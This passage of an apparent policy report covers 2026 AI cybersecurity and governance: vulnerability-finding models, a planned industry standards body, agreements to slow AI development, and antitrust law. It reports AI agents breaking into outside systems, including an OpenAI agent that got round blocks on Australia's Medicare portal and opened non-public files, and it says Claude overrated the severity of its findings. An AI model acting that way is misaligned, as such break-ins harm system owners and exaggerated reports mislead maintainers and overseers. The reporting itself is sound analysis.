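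Poor reports also take up maintainers' scarce time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but minor. These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure that 94% of reviewed findings are real, though that figure covers only findings the outside firms checked. Claude also seems to overrate the severity of its findings. Among ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

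The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling the project a fantastic publicity move, denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objecting that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Anthropic answers that publishing details before people have installed the patches would endanger users, and that it will publish more afterwards. That is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret for a time. As outside evidence of Mythos's ability, Anthropic can point to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

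Garrity accepts that AI is valuable for finding vulnerabilities, but he thinks Anthropic oversold the project and is shifting the checking onto maintainers. In October Anthropic released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves. The tool saves Anthropic's reviewers work, but whether it saves maintainers any depends on how many false alarms it produces. Garrity also observed that attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws. That might mean the flaws matter little, or that Anthropic has kept them secret until somebody fixed them.

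Anthropic has published enough for critics to find weak points in its work. VulnCheck itself wrote in June that the whole industry would face the same difficulties, and that Anthropic was only the first to do this work publicly enough for others to examine it. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for OpenAI or Google from the figures they gave when they launched their programmes.

### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

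A model that can break into systems may do so when its developer did not intend it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Anthropic then found three break-ins by its own models. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents entered outside systems.

The Hugging Face case was one reason OpenAI carried out a wider review in August, which uncovered a break-in almost two months earlier at an Australian government website.

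### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up public medical spending in Australia as part of an internal test. It tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got round the blocks, opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server.

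The portal holds statistics on health care use, not individual medical histories or bank details. OpenAI said the agent had seen only aggregate figures and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government found evidence that it had reached patient records. Investigators also looked at three other systems, belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and the health department of Victoria, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

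TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
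| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the 30 days between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary, and the Frontier Model Forum has a point when it warns that very short deadlines produce confused reports. But OpenAI could have sent a brief warning on the first day and the details later. The weakness its agent had used presumably stayed open during those 30 days.

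OpenAI sent the email to a public mailbox where researchers report flaws. Albanese called both the delay and this form of notice unacceptable. OpenAI was in effect reporting the flaw as a researcher would, although its own system had broken in. The notice was late even by researchers' standards, because coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can repair a flaw before telling the public, and here those people waited a month.

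The Australian government also fell short, since its systems did not detect the intrusion and Services Australia took five days to pass on the warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later used emails and text messages to describe delays and worries in Canberra. A legal reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened the 30 days after discovery but not the 54 days before it. To shorten those 54 days, OpenAI would have had to check what its agents were doing during the test or soon afterwards.

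Albanese raised the matter with OpenAI's Sam Altman. Albanese's government set up a task force to investigate and to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought policymakers should first enforce existing laws against breaking into computers.

Voluntary disclosure worked badly in this case, though it could have gone worse, since OpenAI told Australia about an incident it had not noticed. But the victim, Services Australia, had no say in when OpenAI told it, whom OpenAI wrote to or how much OpenAI investigated first. The companies' earlier exchanges about hackers and jailbreaks would not have helped, because they only connect AI developers with each other.

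### The open letter of 27 August

The Australian government did not yet know about the breach when OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google and more than 100 other organisations in a public letter calling for better security. The letter came out 16 days after OpenAI discovered the break-in and two weeks before it told Services Australia. OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’* counted 116 signatories at publication, and CADE's *Major technology companies call for global push to strengthen cyber defence* later counted more than 150. The signatories included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Mastercard and Visa. Hugging Face also signed, the month after OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

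OpenAI's jointly signed *A call for collective action on cyber defense* expects attacks using AI to become far more common and sophisticated within months. It asks every organisation to make security an immediate priority for its leaders, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the repairs work. It suggests using cheaper AI models for broad searches and frontier models for the hardest problems. It asks security companies to test defences continuously against the newest AI and to help operators of critical infrastructure in person. It also calls on governments to pay for defence where hospitals, water utilities and local authorities cannot, coordinate across borders, widen access to security models and penalise attackers.

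The signatories want AI developers to provide responsible access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical help, especially for poorly funded operators of critical infrastructure. They also want developers to make their agents' identities traceable, invest in authorised testing and private disclosure, and share tools and threat assessments with governments, security firms and open-source maintainers. The three companies were already doing parts of this through Glasswing, Daybreak, CodeMender and Akrites. Traceable agents would be the most useful addition for a victim like Services Australia, which could then have seen whose agent it was dealing with.

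Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* joked that the warning came from the source of the threat. The companies that warned of AI attacks were building the models that make such attacks easier, and they also sell the defence. The letter argues that these abilities are advancing worldwide, so a collective response is needed whatever any single company does. Anthropic made a similar argument for Glasswing. This is a fair reply about other developers, but it is weaker coming from three companies that do much to set the pace of these advances.

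The signatories want security companies to measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. They propose no such metrics for AI developers. They set no amount for the funding and no date for any of their proposals, and they do not ask a developer to warn an organisation promptly when one of the developer's own agents has broken into its systems.

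## July to December 2026: plans for a standards body run by the companies

The August letter contained no targets for AI developers. By the time it appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body that could set targets for companies that build frontier models. They first wanted the federal government to supervise it, but by late September they were reportedly preparing to start without the government.

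### Google's first proposals

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that industry would pay for and a federal department, such as Commerce or the Treasury, would supervise. Its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. Google argued that such a body could pay market salaries and so attract people who understand frontier models.

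Every developer of a frontier model would become a member. Until the new body had its own standards, outside auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its published safety framework. Google's terms for these audits suit the companies. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, a company could address the findings before the auditors finished their report, and the report would go to the new body in confidence. Some secrecy is sensible because an audit may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But an auditor who saw only those documents would probably have missed the break-ins that Anthropic found by searching its own test runs.

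On 14 July Hassabis, then still head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, tried to get round their safeguards or showed signs of deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

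Hassabis wanted independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. The rules could apply to frontier models from any country, including open-weight ones, and would exempt less capable models. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, a power missing from Google's June plan.

Axios reported that week that Amodei wanted something stricter, a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis's milder plan quickly found supporters, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described encouraging talks with the Trump administration and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design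 an AI Regulator* that three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

The White House plan stalled because a draft executive order could not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same events, 李 blames the stall on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

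In early September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, wrote that the company would work with others on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* also quotes his assurance that such standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards and democratic oversight. Hardly any mandatory federal safeguards existed then, so his assurance depended on a law that Congress had yet to pass.

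Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), made the subject front-page news. It gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in the break-in at Hugging Face a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast, which does go far beyond what one incident shows.

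Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could examine both the finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to take the time they need to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He did not propose that companies stop training.

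Altman promised to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work.

On 13 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun their talks before Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed two days later that it was working with the other two on a body similar to the one Hassabis had proposed. Lehane said the companies had been in contact for several weeks. Claims Journal noted that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

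OpenAI's confirmation is the firmest evidence for the plan. The more specific details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies planned to launch their standards body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

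A working group was discussing possible leaders for the standards body, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who had directed the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. But 李 reports that the group had not yet formally contacted some of the people on its list and that others might no longer be under consideration.

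The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body. Both know the subject well, but each would have a conflict of interest. Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI, whose foundation he helps govern. The Authority is supposed to certify auditors, so Barnes might have to judge METR.

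The Authority would also support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The last two tasks would address gaps in the current system. When British lawmakers accused Google of publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro too late, nobody had the power to decide when a model counts as deployed. A reporting rule could have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia within days of discovering the Medicare breach, if it covered victims as well as other AI companies.

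The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The government's testing centre already does some of this work, but members of the group doubted it had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and some wanted tests beyond those it runs. If the Authority does no testing, it will depend on evaluators the companies choose or on a government centre it doesn't control.

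The Authority's scope was also unsettled, as it would define for itself which models count as frontier models. 李 reports that the first round would probably not include Meta or many developers of open-source models, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for the safety of its own products.

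No launch or appointment had become public by early December. In October the White House returned to the subject, publishing a voluntary joint commitment with several leading AI companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. The Authority may therefore end up with closer ties to the government than its planners expected in September.

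Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August, is now chair of Google DeepMind, and has said he will spend more time on policy. On 4 December he backed a set of principles for AI that King Charles presented at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Industry helped write these principles too, and their backers don't intend them as the basis for regulation.

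### What FINRA can do to its members

The companies modelled their planned standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches trading for manipulation, licenses professionals and settles disputes, and its members fund it through fees.

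FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join. FINRA examines its members regularly and can demand their records and question their staff. It can also fine, suspend or expel them, and a firm that resigns or is expelled can generally no longer do business with the public. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly for system failures and misleading information.

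FINRA in turn answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage of one case, that FINRA could not expel a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

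The agency also has to watch the self-regulator. In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was responsible for policing the Nasdaq stock market. Many Nasdaq dealers avoided certain price quotations, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. Two economists noticed the pattern in trading data and published it in 1994. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce the rules against its own members and required it to reform. Although self-regulation had failed, outsiders could see the data and a public agency could act on what they found.

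The planned Authority has much less behind it:

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who serve the public | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Terms undecided; no law requires it |
| Approval of rules | SEC approves most rules | Federal oversight, with no agency named | No government role |
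| Checks | Regular examinations and a right to demand records | Tests up to 30 days before release | Support for outside tests; its own tests undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | None announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not specified |
| Funding | Mostly fees from members | Mostly from industry | Not specified |
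| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | To include independent and open-source experts | Not specified |

Like FINRA, the Authority would write technical standards, but its standards would lack the legal force of FINRA's. A company that disliked a finding could presumably leave and keep selling its models. Large customers, insurers or governments could make leaving costly by buying only from developers the Authority had approved, but none has promised to do so.

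Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors has the same weakness. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas a company invites its evaluators in. Evaluators with good access can still find problems that outsiders would otherwise never hear about, but they can't make the company fix them.

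### Starting without the government

The companies have a reasonable case for not waiting for legislation. When OpenAI confirmed the talks, Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the end of the year, and Trump had just dismissed warnings about the technology as a hoax. In the meantime, an industry body could hire staff, develop tests and train auditors. If Congress acted later, it could give legal force to standards that had already been partly tested. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before California, New York and the European Union required them.

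FINRA's history partly supports this argument. Its predecessor began with voluntary membership, as the AI companies want to, and Congress did not require brokers to join such a body until 1983. But the SEC supervised the predecessor from its founding in 1939, under a law passed the year before, and the AI companies have no such supervisor.

A voluntary body also risks making legislation seem less urgent. According to 李, a person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by founding a new institution, which does not necessarily solve the problem. The Forum took 20 months to agree on how its members would share information. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan.

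The companies say they still want laws. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make developers submit new models to independent evaluators, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. In his second essay on pacing, from 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI may improve itself. These positions are consistent with Lehane's promise to complement mandatory rules. They will be more convincing if the companies keep lobbying for such laws after they set up their own standards body.

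### Rules for challengers

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but questions "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. According to Infocom, he fears that calls for stricter safety could help the leaders stay ahead by letting them set standards for the rest of the market.

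Economists call one version of this strategy raising rivals' costs. Il Foglio applies the idea to Amodei's plan, arguing that Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks the government to impose it on competitors, some of which will find it harder to bear. The newspaper also argues that Anthropic plays both parts in the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which preachers support a ban on selling alcohol on principle and smugglers support it because it is good for business.

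A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with the Authority's standards cost every member $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its annual revenue, based on the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of 2026. A developer with revenue of $200 million would spend 10%. But Hassabis would exempt developers whose models are below the frontier, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested.

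The design of the standards could harm challengers more than the cost. Hassabis wants developers to deal with critical weaknesses found after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off, but a company that has published the weights cannot recall every copy. The three companies could therefore comply with a rule that required a complete repair, while many of their open-weight competitors could not. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but the three companies should not decide on it alone, because they would profit from a strict one.

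Cohere and Meta have their own commercial interest in looser rules, and a voluntary Authority cannot force anything on them. As long as it has no legal power, the more likely danger is that the leading companies will write themselves rules that are easy to meet. The cartel objection becomes much stronger if a government adopts the Authority's standards as law, as Hassabis hoped one would. Independent directors, seats for smaller and open-source developers, and a public agency that has to approve each rule would reduce both dangers. Hassabis's proposal included most of these safeguards, but the reports on the Authority do not show that the companies have kept them.

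### Agreeing on a pace

Common standards for testing or reporting would still leave each company free to develop models as fast as it liked. Amodei's second step would restrict that freedom, which requires far more of competitors than sharing threat information does.

In the earlier example with invented figures, warning a rival about hackers was the better selfish choice as long as the chance of another round was above one in five. Suppose instead that two companies agree to delay their next models. Each gains 5 points per round from the lower risk of disaster, after subtracting the sales it puts off. A company that secretly carries on while its rival waits gains 40, because it takes many of the rival's customers. If cheating ends the agreement, the cheater gains 35 extra points once and loses 5 in each later round. Keeping the promise is therefore the better selfish choice only if the chance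 of another round is above seven in eight. Even that may be too optimistic, since a company whose AI speeds up its own research could cheat briefly and build a lead that its rival never closes.

The number of participants also matters more for a slowdown than for sharing warnings. If OpenAI warns Anthropic about a hacking group, both benefit whether or not Meta takes part, but if the two companies slow down and Meta does not, Meta gains on both. Amodei accepts this point. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

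Companies would also have to reveal more to each other. OpenAI can test a jailbreak that Anthropic sends it and immediately see whether the information is good. To check that Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace, it would need reliable information about Anthropic's unreleased models, which are among the company's closest secrets. Embedded evaluators could provide this information without showing the models to a competitor, which is why Amodei made them his first step. Competition law is another obstacle. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. Lehane saw no need for one, but he was speaking of safety cooperation in general.

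An agreement on pace also needs a measure of progress. One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Companies could agree, for example, that a developer must show adequate safeguards before its model's perplexity falls below 3, a rule that would apply to the second model but not the first.

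Such a limit would miss some dangerous progress. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training could make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so its developer could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model. A broader set of tests would be harder to evade, but the companies would have to agree on what to include, how to weigh the results and who should test models that only their developers have seen.

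## September to December 2026: whether competition law allows cooperation

Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google found a way to measure progress, American competition law might forbid them from agreeing on a limit, so Amodei asked the government for a waiver in his September essay. Within a week, the two federal competition agencies had shown little enthusiasm and four customers had sued. AI companies had complained for years that uncertainty about the same law delays ordinary security work, a claim that is harder to assess.

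### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. It covers only joint conduct, so a company that decides alone to delay its next model, as Anthropic did, does not break it. Courts can infer an unwritten agreement from meetings, messages and behaviour that would make little sense for a company acting alone, but doing the same as a competitor is not enough on its own.

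Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few types outright, or "per se", because these nearly always harm customers. If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less, a court usually won't consider their reasons. Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can answer that it also improved competition, perhaps by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

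Companies can break competition law by exchanging information even if they don't agree on prices. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who told each other, on request, what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. Each remained free to set its own prices, but the exchange helped to keep them stable. Courts generally judge such exchanges under the rule of reason, considering what the companies shared, how recent it was and how many competitors the market has. For frontier AI companies, the abilities and release date of the next model are probably more sensitive than subscription prices.

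### Why danger is no defence

The most awkward precedent for Amodei is a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and produce unsafe buildings and bridges. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Nobody could justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and only Congress could make an exception.

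The argument for an agreed slowdown is much the same as the one about bridges: companies that race each other will release AI models before they are safe. Under the 1978 decision, a court does not have to decide whether Amodei is right. The decision leaves room for competitors to share safety data or write technical standards, since neither depends on the claim that competition is bad. But companies cannot justify reducing competition by showing that doing so makes the public safer. Just Security notes that public safety arguments do not fare well even under the rule of reason.

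### The protection for cyber threat information

Cybersecurity teams faced the same uncertainty more than a decade ago. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, found that companies hesitated to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had advised caution. The agencies declared that competition law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of technical information, such as the signs of an attack or a way to stop it. A legal analysis on Mondaq contrasts this with information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans, which remains sensitive.

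The statement described only how two agencies would use their own discretion. Customers and state governments could still sue. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Under this law, private companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other against them, for cybersecurity purposes. The act does not protect companies that exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

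The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It originally ran for ten years, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and has since depended on short extensions. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it to 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to Congress on 1 November to defend that provision. Political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency are one reason Congress has not passed a long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax.

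### Five exchanges, from safest to riskiest

Suppose that Anthropic considers five ways of cooperating with OpenAI and Google.

If Anthropic sends OpenAI and Google DeepMind the internet addresses used by a group that has attacked its servers, the legal risk is very small, because the information concerns an outsider and does not help the recipients set prices or plan products. The risk rises if the three also agree to refuse the same customers. Each company may decide on its own to close an account after a rival's warning, but a joint decision can look like a boycott, in which competitors act together to shut someone out of a market. That risk helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum's members had not discussed how to counter model copying.

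If Anthropic told OpenAI and Google DeepMind about a jailbreak that works on Claude, it might work on their models too. Knowing about a weakness in Claude might help OpenAI's sales staff a little, but OpenAI would mostly learn how to make its own product safer. A court applying the rule of reason would find a large benefit and very little harm. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives less certain protection here, because Congress wrote it for attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, and getting a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon doesn't clearly threaten any of these.

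If Anthropic told OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March that, in tests, a model due in June found software flaws twice as well as any on sale, OpenAI might rush its own release, or take its time because it knew it was ahead. Either way, it would be deciding with knowledge that competitors normally lack. The rule of reason would probably apply, and much would depend on the details. Anthropic could reduce the risk by leaving out dates, by restricting the results to safety staff, or by giving them to an independent evaluator that tells the others only about the danger. Federal guidance for health care, which the Justice Department withdrew in 2023, treated certain exchanges as safe if a third party collected the data, at least five providers contributed and the figures were more than three months old. It would have suited AI badly anyway, since only three companies are involved and a three-month-old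 warning may be useless.

**A shared release standard.** The three agree on tests that a model should pass before release. Courts often accept safety standards because customers benefit from them, but they look at how competitors wrote the rules and whom the rules exclude. In 1988 the US Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to a steel company that had packed a standards meeting with its own supporters to keep plastic tubing for electrical wires out of an influential safety code. The planned Standards Authority could face a similar claim if it excluded open-weight models without a good technical reason. A 2004 statute reduces the liability of standards organisations that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals, but it does not protect the companies taking part. The standard is close to advice if each developer decides for itself whether to release a model that fails, but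 a promise by all three not to release it would restrict output.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could promise not to train a more capable model for six months. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a promise can count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that a court might condemn it per se, meaning without weighing its benefits. A judge could hesitate to apply that rule to something so unusual, but even then the companies could not use their main argument, that racing is dangerous.

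In 1969 the Justice Department sued American car makers over an agreed delay, accusing them of having conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. The car makers had presented their joint research and patent sharing as cooperation on a public problem. They settled without a trial. AI companies that agreed to a delay would be holding back something dangerous rather than a remedy. That is a large moral difference, but under the 1978 decision it may not help them in court.

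The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees rule-of-reason review and lower damages to joint research ventures that notify the government. Its protection is only partial, as Holland & Knight points out, and generally does not cover members' promises to hold back their other research.

An April analysis by ProMarket argued that Project Glasswing, which is already under way, could breach Section 1, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. The project's members share sensitive technical information and get a model that others cannot buy. The exclusive access is probably the weaker ground for complaint, since a company may normally choose its own customers if it makes the choice alone.

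### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Lehane took the same position three days later. The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because conversations about testing and reporting carry much less legal risk than conversations about pace.

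Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said on 15 September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, which sounded to him like "moat digging" to protect the companies from challengers (NDTV Profit). Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The objection is serious when the exemption would cover a release standard or a slowdown, but it has little force against sharing jailbreaks, because a challenger loses nothing when OpenAI repairs a flaw.

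Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for new law. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products and made no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. He is probably right about most such collaboration, but a company's lawyers still have to judge in advance what a court will consider legitimate.

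Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, was more accommodating. On 17 September he said that the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI, and he offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he added that none had asked for one. That is odd, because the industry had complained about antitrust law for years. Companies seem to have approached the government soon afterwards with a bigger request than Amodei's. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

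In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published anonymous answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another argued that the agencies should not weigh lost competition against greater safety, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and the agencies lack the expertise. The Chamber chose the experts and gave no count of their answers, so this is only a rough indication of opinion in the field.

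The case for a statute rests mainly on speed and on who can sue. Just Security argues that a business review letter often takes months, whereas researchers may need to warn a competitor before attackers find the same flaw. Some will not give the warning if it first requires a lengthy legal review. Guidance also leaves companies exposed to private plaintiffs and state law, as it did in 2014. The article's writers helped shape the bill they recommend, but both points are sound.

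The agencies have added to the uncertainty. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should contain. By early December 2026 they had published neither a replacement nor an update of the 2014 statement for AI. The clearest promise in the old guidelines would have done little to help the three companies. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the agencies promised not to challenge collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market, and the three companies almost certainly hold more than that.

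### The Banks-Schiff bill

A bill introduced before Amodei's essay appeared would give the companies much of what he asked for. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two members of the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assist each other against a list of AI security risks. These include theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI.

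Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce the same risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but would not have to wait for its approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, which makes sense if it describes an unrepaired weakness. But customers would also have no right to learn that a pause exists or how long it will last, and there is less reason to keep that secret.

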